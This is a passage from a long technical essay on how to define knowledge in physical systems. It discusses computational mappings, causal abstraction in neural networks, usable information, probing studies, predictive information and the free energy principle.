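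### Shagrir's circuit with two computations

Even a system that meets all of Chalmers's conditions may implement more than one computation. Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs and three ranges of output:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | Above 5 volts |
| Both below 2.5 volts | Below 2.5 volts |
| Anything else | Between 2.5 and 5 volts |

If you count anything above 5 volts as 1 and the rest as 0, the device outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If you set the threshold at 2.5 volts instead, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both readings hold for every possible input, and neither involves a contrived list of states.

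Shagrir also describes a gate that is an AND gate on both readings. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are, below 2.5 volts if at least one input is, and in between otherwise. If you alternate the two kinds of gate in a chain of four, the gates compute AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Engineers could in principle use this method to build very large circuits that run two different programs at once.

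Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter can implement several automata and might have two minds, as a powerful computer might if it ran two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this counts against the theory that the right program is enough for a mind. For a definition of knowledge, the more immediate difficulty is determining a state's content, meaning what it is about and what it represents as true. Suppose two sensors each send 3 volts to the gate that is AND on both readings, and that 1 stands for an open window. The inputs and output are then all 0 on one reading and all 1 on the other. The same voltages can therefore mean that both windows are shut or that both are open, and the computation doesn't determine which.

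You could try to choose between the thresholds by looking at what the output does. If an arm moves only when the output is above 2.5 volts, that seems to favour the lower threshold. Shagrir replies that the arm might move strongly above 5 volts and weakly between 2.5 and 5, so you would have to decide whether a weak movement counts as moving. You could instead specify the inputs and outputs physically, but then a robot with metal arms could never carry out the same computation as a person.

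### Mappings that someone can state in advance

Another reply to Putnam is that you can group the rock's states only if you already know the result of the computation. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) defines physical computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. Someone or something encodes a problem in the system, lets the system run and decodes the result. Nobody can use the rock this way, because to fill in the last row of the table, you have to observe the rock at 12:03 and already know that the automaton will be in state B. Similarly, you couldn't learn the product of 384,384 and 20,201 from a rock, because you would need the product to write the mapping.

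The useful requirement is that you can state and apply the mapping without having already done the computation. Being able to state it in advance is not quite enough. We know a good clock's states before it runs, so you could write a table that matches each tick with a step of a multiplication, but you would have to do the multiplication yourself to write the table.

Horsman and colleagues also require something that encodes and decodes. It could be another machine and doesn't have to be human or conscious. They compare a computer without such a user to Egyptian hieroglyphs when nobody could read them, which they regard as only potentially communication. This requirement works for laptops but not for the sealed shipping container, where the tester doesn't know what is using what. It would also rule out the map on the sunken ship.

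Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, explain why the problem is harder for things that nobody designed. A laptop's designers choose which voltages count as 1 before it runs. But nobody chose a decoding for a brain or an ant colony, so a scientist has to infer one, and infinitely many computations may fit. The scientist can still partly meet the requirement to fix the decoding in advance by choosing it based on some runs and then checking it on others.

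### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Researchers who study neural networks run similar tests. A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers, called layers, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers are called activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler algorithm correctly describes what such a system does. Roughly, each change to a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as a corresponding change in the network.

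*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and you have to say whether that relation is the same for both pairs. The answer is no for two circles followed by a star and a square. It is yes for a circle and a triangle followed by a star and a square, because the objects differ in both pairs. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair match, checks whether the right pair match, and compares the two results.

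To test whether a network uses this algorithm, you run it on the two circles followed by the star and the square, for which the right answer is no. You also run it on an input where the left pair is a circle and a triangle, and copy the activations that supposedly store whether the left pair matches from that run into the first run. In the algorithm, this change would make both pairs count as different, so the answer would become yes. The network passes the test if its answer also becomes yes.

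This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The procedure is a practical version of Chalmers's requirement about what the system would have done in a different state, since the researcher puts the network into that state and observes the result.

The right activations to copy are hard to find because networks tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons, so the variable may not have any neurons to itself. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, and look for the variable in part of that list. According to Geiger and colleagues, an earlier study of a network trained on the task with pairs could not find the algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but did find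 it after rotating the activations, a simple linear map.

### Any network and any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Here, "implements" means that the network would pass all the interchange tests for the algorithm.

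One assumption is that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so the activations in any layer determine the input. Another is that, for every layer and every output, some activations in that layer would produce that output. It must also be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for sentences, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though they acknowledge exceptions.

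The two main assumptions roughly explain the result. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can assign them whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. And because every output is reachable, the map can turn each combination of copied values into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network plays the role of Chalmers's record of inputs, and the map supplies the algorithm. Chalmers's condition about distinct regions would block this, since an unrestricted map can spread each variable over the whole layer, but it would also exclude the rotated variables that networks seem to use.

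The experiments are more striking than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, the researchers gave language models a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, followed by the start of another in which Kristi gives it to somebody. The model has to supply the indirect object, "Juana". The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The models were Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

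With a sufficiently complex alignment map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for untrained, randomly initialised models of every size, although the map itself had been trained on the algorithm's answers. The largest model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map was nearly perfect throughout. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training. On the task with two pairs, complex maps also reached over 80 per cent with a small random network.

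Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. They call this a dilemma because requiring linear maps avoids triviality but may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Their results with linear maps incline them to think the model encodes this information linearly, but they admit they can't justify this formally.

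A further experiment suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. The alignment map failed when it was trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with different names. The researchers compare the perfect maps in their theorem to extreme overfitting, in which a method fits the cases used to construct it so closely that it is useless for others.

### How Geiger, Harding and Icard respond

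Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of the arguments by Putnam and Searle. They still accept that every such network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense. You can use the map to work out how to intervene in the network to get the effects that the algorithm predicts, which is a real fact about the network. But they deny that every true claim of this sort is a good explanation of what the network does.

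Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with two pairs that never separately computes whether the right pair match. It stores whether the left pair match and calculates the answer directly from all four objects. You can work out whether the right pair match from these two values. For example, if the left pair match and the answer is yes, the right pair must match too. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the obvious algorithm. But setting the recovered variable to a chosen value means rewiring parts of the circuit, and they doubt that we would want to explain the circuit's success by saying it represents whether the right pair match.

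The question matters when we want to predict something new. Suppose a child does well at the task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she has a general way of checking whether two things are the same, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, the brain state that we took to be about sameness was at best about sameness among shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite work on language models that had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as prices in another currency.

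On this view, a good mapping fits the way the system works, so it puts new inputs in the right group without being adjusted. The map that failed on new names did not do this. Geiger and colleagues allow nonlinear maps too, because some small networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size, which a linear map can't separate. The researchers expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

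This is a good way to choose an algorithm for an explanation, but it is incomplete as part of a definition of knowledge. Geiger and colleagues tie good explanations to the interests of the people who want them, but what a vacuum cleaner knows about its owner shouldn't depend on what a researcher wants to predict. The problem is smaller than it looks, because whether a given mapping works for new inputs is a fact about the machine, and interests only determine which new inputs matter.

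### What a restriction on mappings has to do

A mapping can't show that a region knows something unless it works for cases that weren't used to construct it and allows for the region to make mistakes. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as if it matched. If any algorithm and mapping are allowed, you can always find an algorithm that makes exactly this exception and that the network implements perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling the exception an error requires a reason to prefer a simpler algorithm that the network doesn't quite follow.

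The length of the mapping might supply such a reason. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) similarly proposes that a system knows a domain, such as multiplication, if it can give ever more independent correct answers while its description stays the same length. A rule for multiplying numbers of any size passes this test, while a printed multiplication table fails because it needs a new entry for each new problem. The test is too narrow as a definition of knowledge, since a computer that has stored the location of one object knows something without having any general method. But it is useful for mappings, because the mapping for Putnam's rock needs a new entry for every minute, whereas a computer's mapping, such as "above 5 volts counts as 1", stays the same however long the computer runs.

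Requiring the mapping to be short is still not enough, because a very short mapping can relate a clock to any program. Each tick stands for whatever state the program reaches after that many steps. Anyone who uses this mapping has to run the program to find out what a tick means, so the mapping does all the computing. The maps that succeeded with random language models have a similar fault, because the maps, not the models, had learned the task.

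A restriction therefore has to limit how much computation the mapping performs, so that the region performs most of it. This would separate a vacuum cleaner that only logs its owner's movements from one that has computed the owner's habits, because someone reading the log would still have to count the outings to find the habits. The limit can't be zero, because even reading a memory cell means comparing a voltage with a threshold. What a region knows will then depend on how much computation a reader can use to extract it.

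## Information that a limited reader can extract

Another definition limits how much a reader may compute, so that a region holds knowledge of a fact if a sufficiently simple or fast decoder can read the fact off it. Several commenters on Flint's posts arrived at versions of this idea. Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only under some interpretation, but that you could look for the simplest interpretation that works. Flint asked whether there was then no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. Under a limit on decoders, the two differ because a simple decoder can read those facts off the artifact but not off the rock.

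### Short programs and fast programs

Leong suggested measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), you consider every program that outputs x and then stops, and take the length of the shortest one. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will produce it.

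Chloe Thompson, the reader who wanted to measure knowledge by the lengths of programs, defined the knowledge that a region in state r has of a fact x as

K(x) − K(x|r),

where K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives r as input. Suppose x is the location of an object, to forty patternless digits, and r is a sheet of paper with those digits on it. Without the paper, the program has to contain the digits, which takes about 133 bits. With the paper, it only has to copy them, so the paper holds about 133 bits of knowledge. Thompson accepted that a dot drawn on a map at random would also count if it happened to mark the right spot.

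Thompson wanted the measure to reflect how hard it is to work out what you need from information, such as the shape of a track from a go-kart's raw sensor readings. It was meant to ignore how hard the information is to get at, as when a map is locked in a safe. But K measures only the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. Given a card with the rules of chess, a short program could find the best move in every position by examining every possible game, though it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The card would therefore count as holding complete knowledge of perfect play.

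Thompson noticed the mistake and withdrew the proposal. Thompson had also found that the measure is, on average, close to ordinary mutual information, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves. The same counterexamples would therefore apply to it.

Counting only programs that finish quickly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a computer encrypts a megabyte of text with a 256-bit key and then destroys the key and the original. A program that contains the key can recover the text quickly, and it is only a little longer than the key. K(x|r) is therefore tiny even with a time limit, although nobody who opened the container could find that program. Finzi and colleagues describe a similar failure with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast observer can distinguish from coin tosses without the seed. The string still has low time-limited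 complexity, because the generator and the seed together make a short, fast program that outputs it.

### Usable information

The trouble with the encrypted text is that we could choose the decoder after seeing the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family of decoders, V, in advance. Each decoder looks at the state X of a region and assigns a probability to every possible value of a fact Y. Its error is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which is 0 bits if it was certain and right, and 1 bit if it gave the truth a probability of one half. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error that the decoders in V can achieve when they look at X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve without looking. The V-information is the difference:

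I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is just mutual information.

Suppose the computer in the container finds an object in one of 16 places and writes a page of English that mentions the place. It encrypts the page with a new random key in each run, then destroys the key and the original. In practice only one key will turn the file back into English, so a reader with unlimited time could find the object by trying every key. The mutual information is therefore 4 bits. If V contains only fast decoders and the encryption is good, the V-information is practically zero, because no fast decoder does noticeably better than guessing. Decrypting the file raises the V-information to 4 bits. The key has to change between runs because otherwise V would include a fast decoder with the key built in.

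Xu and colleagues make the same point with the RSA cipher, and conclude that computation can create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Usable information also gives a better result for the vacuum cleaner whose owner goes out either nine mornings in ten or one morning in ten. Suppose V contains only decoders that read a single memory cell. From the log, such a decoder can find out whether the owner went out on one morning, which gives 0.53 bits about the habit. Once the machine has worked out the habit and stored it in one cell, the decoder can get the whole bit.

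V-information also handles arithmetic, provided the numbers vary. A reader who can only copy one digit gets almost no information about the middle digit of a long product from a slip of paper showing the two factors, but gets all 3.3 bits from a calculator's display. A single fixed product, such as 384,384 × 20,201, is still a problem because Xu and colleagues require that any prediction a decoder can make after looking also be available without looking. Some decoder in V therefore always gives the right answer without looking, so the V-information is zero.

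Like mutual information, V-information is an average over many runs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the evidence. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely and a memory cell records the correct one 90% of the time, reading the cell is worth about 0.85 bits when its record is correct and −2.3 bits when it is wrong.

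### The dispute over probes

In 2019 and 2020, language model researchers had a similar argument about probes. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from a network's activations, the network may have represented the grammar, or the probe itself may have learned it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tried to distinguish probes that find information in a model's activations from probes that memorise the labels they are trained on. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels used for parts of speech, then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising them. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got 97.2 per cent of the parts of speech right and 71.2 per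 cent of the random labels. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Its success at parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity and recommend probes with high selectivity. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can change which part of a network seems to contain more knowledge. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

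Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the answer. By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations cannot contain more information about the grammar than the sentence it receives. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. The most accurate probe available, however complicated, therefore gives the best estimate of mutual information. But a perfect probe would reveal only facts about the language, not the network.

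Pimentel and colleagues also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when memory is a large part of knowing a language. They concluded that researchers needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, and said that Xu and colleagues may have provided one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offered another, which penalises a probe's complexity as well as its errors.

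The argument is correct, but like the data recorder example, it is a reason not to define knowledge as mutual information. Mutual information does not increase when a network makes the grammar readable by a simple probe.

### When the decoder already knows the answer

Some newer decoders are whole language models that take in another model's activations and describe them in English. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. The model learned these details, but two decoding methods, using a language model that had never seen the biographies, got none of the answers right.

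In a further experiment, the decoder had learned about the invented people, but the model whose activations it read had not. The two methods still named the right favourite food 38 and 45 per cent of the time. Guessing explains some of this, since there were at most ten foods to choose from, but Li and colleagues conclude that the answers came from the decoder's own knowledge.

A test based on V-information can still attribute the decoder's knowledge to the network. If the activations contain a person's name, a decoder that knows the person can work out the food associated with them, just as it could from a name badge. The tester therefore has to subtract what the decoder could work out from the network's input alone, or make sure that the decoder had no chance to learn the facts in question.

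In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) take the second precaution. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. If you pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one, the model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They asked three language models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and used separate questions to train a linear probe to judge from the models' activations whether an answer was right.

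By this measure, the probe found 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best method that used only the models' output probabilities. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This comes close to what people working on ELK want, since the probe extracts answers that the model itself doesn't give. The result leaves open whether the model can use those answers.

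### Whether a network uses what a probe can read

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers often remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied this test to small networks trained to close brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). Probes could read how many brackets were open at each point, but removing that information did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single link through which the network reads the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

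The network may still have used the information about open brackets. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues found signs that this information helps determine where the network attends. A test that removes information at one point in a network can miss its contribution elsewhere. It is also unclear whether such tiny networks are a good guide to larger ones.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a nine-billion-parameter model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 100 features that mattered most to a probe for truth, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with about 6 per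 cent for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and about 1 per cent for random features. In one test, nearly all the flips were from "true" to "false", whichever was correct, so the removals did not make the model honest.

How well a probe can read information from a layer may not match how much that layer affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

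More powerful probes make the problem worse. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe with access to all the activations in a layer could tell tasks apart at every layer of one model, so it did not show which layer mattered. A much more restricted probe narrowed the search to the early layers, but only intervention identified the layer with the largest effect.

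Together, the studies suggest that a model uses a readable fact when changing the specific activations that carry it changes the output in the way one would expect from the fact. A high probe score alone does not show that the model uses the fact. This distinction is very important for explaining what drives a model's answers, but less important for a decoder-based definition of knowledge, which is meant to include information that nobody uses, such as the map on the sunken ship.

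### A timetable, a carving and a textbook

A printed railway timetable easily passes the decoder test. You can find out when the next train leaves by looking along a row and copying a number, which would be just as easy if the timetable hung in an abandoned station. The sunken map also passes, for decoders that can read charts. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, one reader compared such a map with a disk of 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. You could eventually work out the coastline from the video, so it holds some knowledge of the coast, but in a much less usable form. Under this definition, the map therefore ranks above the data recorder, though the recorder can still count as having some knowledge.

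Natural records are harder to exclude. Counting tree rings is simple, so the definition still counts a tree as knowing its age. The computer's case also passes if each of the 16 places leaves its own pattern of changes, because a table with 16 entries is enough to decode them. The table becomes unmanageable only if the case starts each run in a different and complicated state. The orbiting rock probably fails, which is an improvement on mutual information, but it fails because its record is messy, and a rock with a tidy record would pass.

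Flint compares the carved record of the moon's path with a textbook on Newtonian mechanics to show that being easy to read is not enough to define knowledge. You can read the moon's position on any recorded night directly from the carving. To calculate it from the textbook, you would need some observations of the moon and a good deal of arithmetic. But the textbook would also help you aim a cannon or put a satellite into orbit.

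Leong suggested giving points for each fact a decoder recovers, weighted by importance, and comparing the total with the decoder's complexity. The textbook might then score highest because its laws answer so many questions. But somebody has to choose the questions and the weights, and Leong doubted that knowledge has a good definition independent of goals.

V-information handles the textbook no better than mutual information does, because the laws of nature are the same in every run. We could instead give last week's observations of the moon to hypothetical readers who know no physics but can follow written instructions, and compare their predictions with and without the book. The book would improve their predictions a lot, but only because we had decided what the readers didn't know.

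A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, and Flint assumed that a description of the fundamental laws of physics would too. Flint asked Leong what, then, gives the description its power. Finzi and colleagues can separate the two with a measure of structure they call epiplexity. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data within a time limit, counting both the program and the details it leaves unexplained. Epiplexity is the length of that program. Random strings have almost none, because a very short program that treats every string as equally likely does as well as any.

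Epiplexity, the amount of structure a limited reader can extract, explains why a random string is useless, but it is a poor measure of power. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, while a list of a city's street names might fill a book. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

### Knowledge in the object or for a reader

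All these results depend on V, the set of allowed decoders. If V is too broad, V-information becomes mutual information, and the definition counts the rock as knowing about human affairs. A map in a computer file doesn't count as knowledge if V is too narrow to include a decoder that can interpret the file. Limiting V to "the simple decoders" doesn't settle which ones to include, because a decoder that is simple for a computer may be too hard for a sailor to use.

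The definition therefore describes a relation between a region, a fact and a family of readers. This relation is still objective. It is a fact about salt that it dissolves in water and not in oil. Similarly, it is a fact about an encrypted file that only people with the key can read it. But the statement that the file "contains knowledge" is incomplete unless it specifies the readers.

One commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* thought this explained our judgment about the sunken map, and that we count maps as knowledge because we expect there to be people who can read them. Another proposed that a parchment holds knowledge of a coastline for a navigator to the extent that the navigator can adjust their behaviour to the coastline by looking only at the parchment. The second commenter then found a difficult case for this proposal, a navigator on the other side of the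 world who could read the map but has no reason to use it.

For a neural network, a less arbitrary choice of reader is the rest of the network, whose architecture determines what it can extract. Pimentel and colleagues note that the advantage of simple probes may be that they show whether information is in a form that later parts of the system can easily use.

The same choice makes sense for the robot vacuum cleaner. Suppose it keeps an encrypted model of its owner's psychology, and its motor controller has the key. No fast decoder available to the owner can read the model, but the machine can, so the owner has reason to worry. If the key has been lost, the machine still has the encrypted file but can't use it. To tell these cases apart in an unlabelled region, a tester would first have to find out which parts of the region read which others.

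## Use in prediction

Under the predictive definition, a system knows about its surroundings to the extent that its present state predicts what they will do. A tester can check whether a region's state predicts what happens next without working out which parts of the region read which others. In the comments on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a reader asked Flint whether knowledge was information that "pays rent" in anticipated experiences. Flint said yes, but wanted to know what that looks like in physics, especially for a robot vacuum cleaner whose answers nobody trusts.

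The tester can measure predictive use as the mutual information between the region's state at one moment and what the environment does afterwards, without requiring the machine to answer any questions. The map on the sunken ship passes this test, because the coast will have the same shape tomorrow whether or not anybody reads the map. The setting of an alarm clock can also be used to predict noise in the bedroom at seven, but only because the clock will make the noise. The tester should therefore count only events that the region doesn't cause.

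### How much of a record is predictive

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, explain why prediction might matter so much. Animals gather information to guide their actions, and acting takes time, so information can help only if it bears on how the world will be when they act. The predictive information in a stream of data is the mutual information between its past and its future. If H(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, and the statistics of the stream don't change over time, then

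predictive information = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′),

where T is the length of the past and T′ the length of the future. Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to time cancels out. As the record gets longer, the predictive share of it therefore shrinks towards zero.

The vacuum cleaner's log of its owner's mornings, for example, contains roughly 48 bits after 100 mornings, but about 47 of them concern chance variations that have no bearing on later mornings. Only 1 bit, which records which of the two habits the owner has, is predictive, so a machine that stores the habit and erases the log can predict practically as well.

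More complicated patterns leave more to learn, but the predictive information still grows slowly. If the pattern depends on K adjustable numbers, the predictive information in N observations grows as (K/2) log₂ N. For an owner who goes out each morning with a fixed but unknown probability, K is 1, and increasing the observations from 100 mornings to 10,000 adds only about 3.3 bits.

However, the tester can't rank the model above the recorder by the amount of predictive information alone, because the data-processing inequality applies to predictions too. To tell them apart, the tester also has to consider how much information the region stores that isn't needed to predict well.

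### The smallest set of states that predicts optimally

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp stays dark for one second or lights up for two, after which the coin is tossed again. One flash can follow another without a gap, so every unbroken stretch of light lasts an even number of seconds. To predict the lamp as well as possible, you only need to know whether it is halfway through a flash.

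| State | Next second | State after that |
|---|---|---|
| Between flashes | Dark (probability 1/2) | Between flashes |
| Between flashes | Lit (probability 1/2) | Mid-flash |
| Mid-flash | Lit (certain) | Between flashes |

An epsilon-machine groups together past sequences that give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. These groups are its states, and each new observation moves it from one state to another. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that, under reasonable conditions, the epsilon-machine stores the least information of any set of states that predicts as well, and that it is the only one that achieves this minimum.

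The lamp is mid-flash half as often as it is between flashes, so the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The entropy of the state is therefore 0.918 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) analyses the same pattern as a string of 0s and 1s and finds that all 0.918 bits are predictive. A complete recording of 1,000 seconds would contain about 668 bits, because the coin tosses add two thirds of a bit per second, but it couldn't predict the lamp any better than the two-state machine.

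A recorder that keeps only the last ten seconds can do worse than the two-state machine. If the lamp was lit throughout, the recording doesn't show whether the latest flash is over, and the probability that it is over is 2/3, the same as without the recording. This happens only about 3 per cent of the time, but it can happen with a recording of any fixed length. Once the two-state machine has detected a dark second, its state always shows whether the latest flash is over.

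Even the best predictor may have to store bits that are not predictive, as another of Mahoney and colleagues' examples shows. In it, a lamp is lit or dark at random each second, except that a dark second is always followed by a lit one. The best predictor remembers whether the last second was dark, which again takes 0.918 bits. Without that memory, the uncertainty about the next second is 0.918 bits, and with it the average uncertainty is still 0.667 bits, so only 0.252 of the stored bits are predictive. The result on wasted energy from Still and colleagues applies to the rest. The tester therefore has to compare a region with the smallest optimal predictor of the same surroundings.

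Even this comparison penalizes systems with large memories. A vacuum cleaner that works out its owner's habit and also keeps the log stores far more than it needs for prediction, but it surely doesn't know less than one that deleted the log. A better test is whether some part of the region tracks the states of the epsilon-machine in a form that a simple decoder can read. A machine with both the habit and the log passes this test, while a machine with only the log fails. But the test again requires deciding which decoders to allow.

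### Pendulums and tide tables

Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam can synchronize, because each shakes the beam slightly. If you divide a swing into eight equally long phases, the phase of one pendulum then gives you 3 bits of information about the other. Bialek and colleagues note that a periodic system is completely predictable once you know its phase, so those 3 bits are all there is to know about the neighbour's future at that level of detail. The pendulum also has no superfluous phases, so it matches its neighbour's epsilon-machine perfectly, as does the neighbour itself.

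Few people would say that the pendulums know about each other. You could accept that they know a very small amount, but under the definition they are perfect predictors, better than any weather forecaster. This is because the definition measures success relative to how much there is to predict, and there is very little to predict about a pendulum.

A printed table of next year's high tides at one harbour raises a different difficulty, because it may predict those tides as well as an oceanographer but has no entries for the year after or for the next harbour along the coast. A lookup table for the lamp that lists what follows every possible ten-second sequence could need 1,024 rows and would still fail after ten lit seconds, while the two-state machine needs three short rules and works indefinitely.

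The tide table contains a good deal of knowledge about the tides at one harbour, but it lacks whatever would allow the oceanographer to predict the tides elsewhere. A test limited to that harbour and year can't detect this difference between the table and the oceanographer.

Some knowledge has no predictive value, so prediction is not necessary for knowledge. A woman may remember what her grandfather whispered to her sixty years ago, although nobody else heard it and nothing around her now depends on it. Her memory predicts nothing except perhaps her own behaviour, yet she knows what he said. Knowledge of arithmetic and the laws of nature also counts as zero bits, as it did under plain mutual information.

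### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers a more ambitious account, which covers systems with or without brains. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set out its main ingredients. The account divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states of its surroundings, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as the activity of an eye, and active states, such as the position of a limb. Once you know the state of the blanket, the internal and external states give no further information about each other:

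p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

The next step links internal states to external ones. Leaving active states aside, each sensory state has a corresponding average internal state and average external state. If no two sensory states share an average internal state, each average internal state identifies one sensory state, and therefore one average external state. In the theory, the internal state counts as a belief about the surroundings, a bell curve centred on that average external state. Free energy roughly measures how badly this belief fits the sensory data, and a system that reduces it performs approximate inference.

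A stone might qualify as inferring the temperature of the air around it. Suppose that once you know the stone's surface temperature, knowing its core temperature adds no information about the air temperature. Each core temperature then corresponds to a bell curve over air temperatures, which you can read as the stone's inference.

The blanket condition also excludes things that a definition of knowledge should include. If the internal states give no information about the surroundings beyond what the blanket gives, a system can't know more about its surroundings than its present sensory and active states show. But a computer that has found an object and then turned its camera away still has the location in memory, and so does a person who has seen an object and then closed their eyes. You could include the whole history of the sensory states in the blanket, and Virgo and colleagues do something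 like this when they compare the theory with their own, but then the present boundary would no longer be enough.

The theory further assumes that the system and its surroundings together have a stationary distribution, meaning that the probabilities of their joint states don't change over time. The mutual information between the inside and the outside then doesn't change either. This is a serious drawback for Flint, whose question was how to tell that knowledge is accumulating.

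Virgo and colleagues add that a standard statement of the theory has known technical problems, and cite Aguilera and colleagues among its critics. They also point out that the theory derives a system's supposed beliefs from the true statistics of its environment. They prefer to keep the beliefs separate from the true statistics, because a reasoner can be consistent and still be wrong.

### When a machine can count as a Bayesian reasoner

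Their alternative looks only at the machine. A machine has a set of states, a set of possible inputs and a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation assigns to each state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact, and adds a model of how that fact produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities are those that Bayes' rule gives. For a hidden fact h that doesn't change, an input s and a move from state y to state y′, the condition is

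p(h in state y) × p(s if h) = p(s in state y) × p(h in state y′).

One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. You can interpret it as inferring whether a coin lands heads three times in four or one time in four. At a count of k, the probability it assigns to the first option is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ), which is 1/2 at zero, 3/4 at one and 9/10 at two. If the count is one and the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 3/4 to 9/10, which matches the counter's new count of two. If the next toss is tails, the count returns to one and the probability to 3/4.

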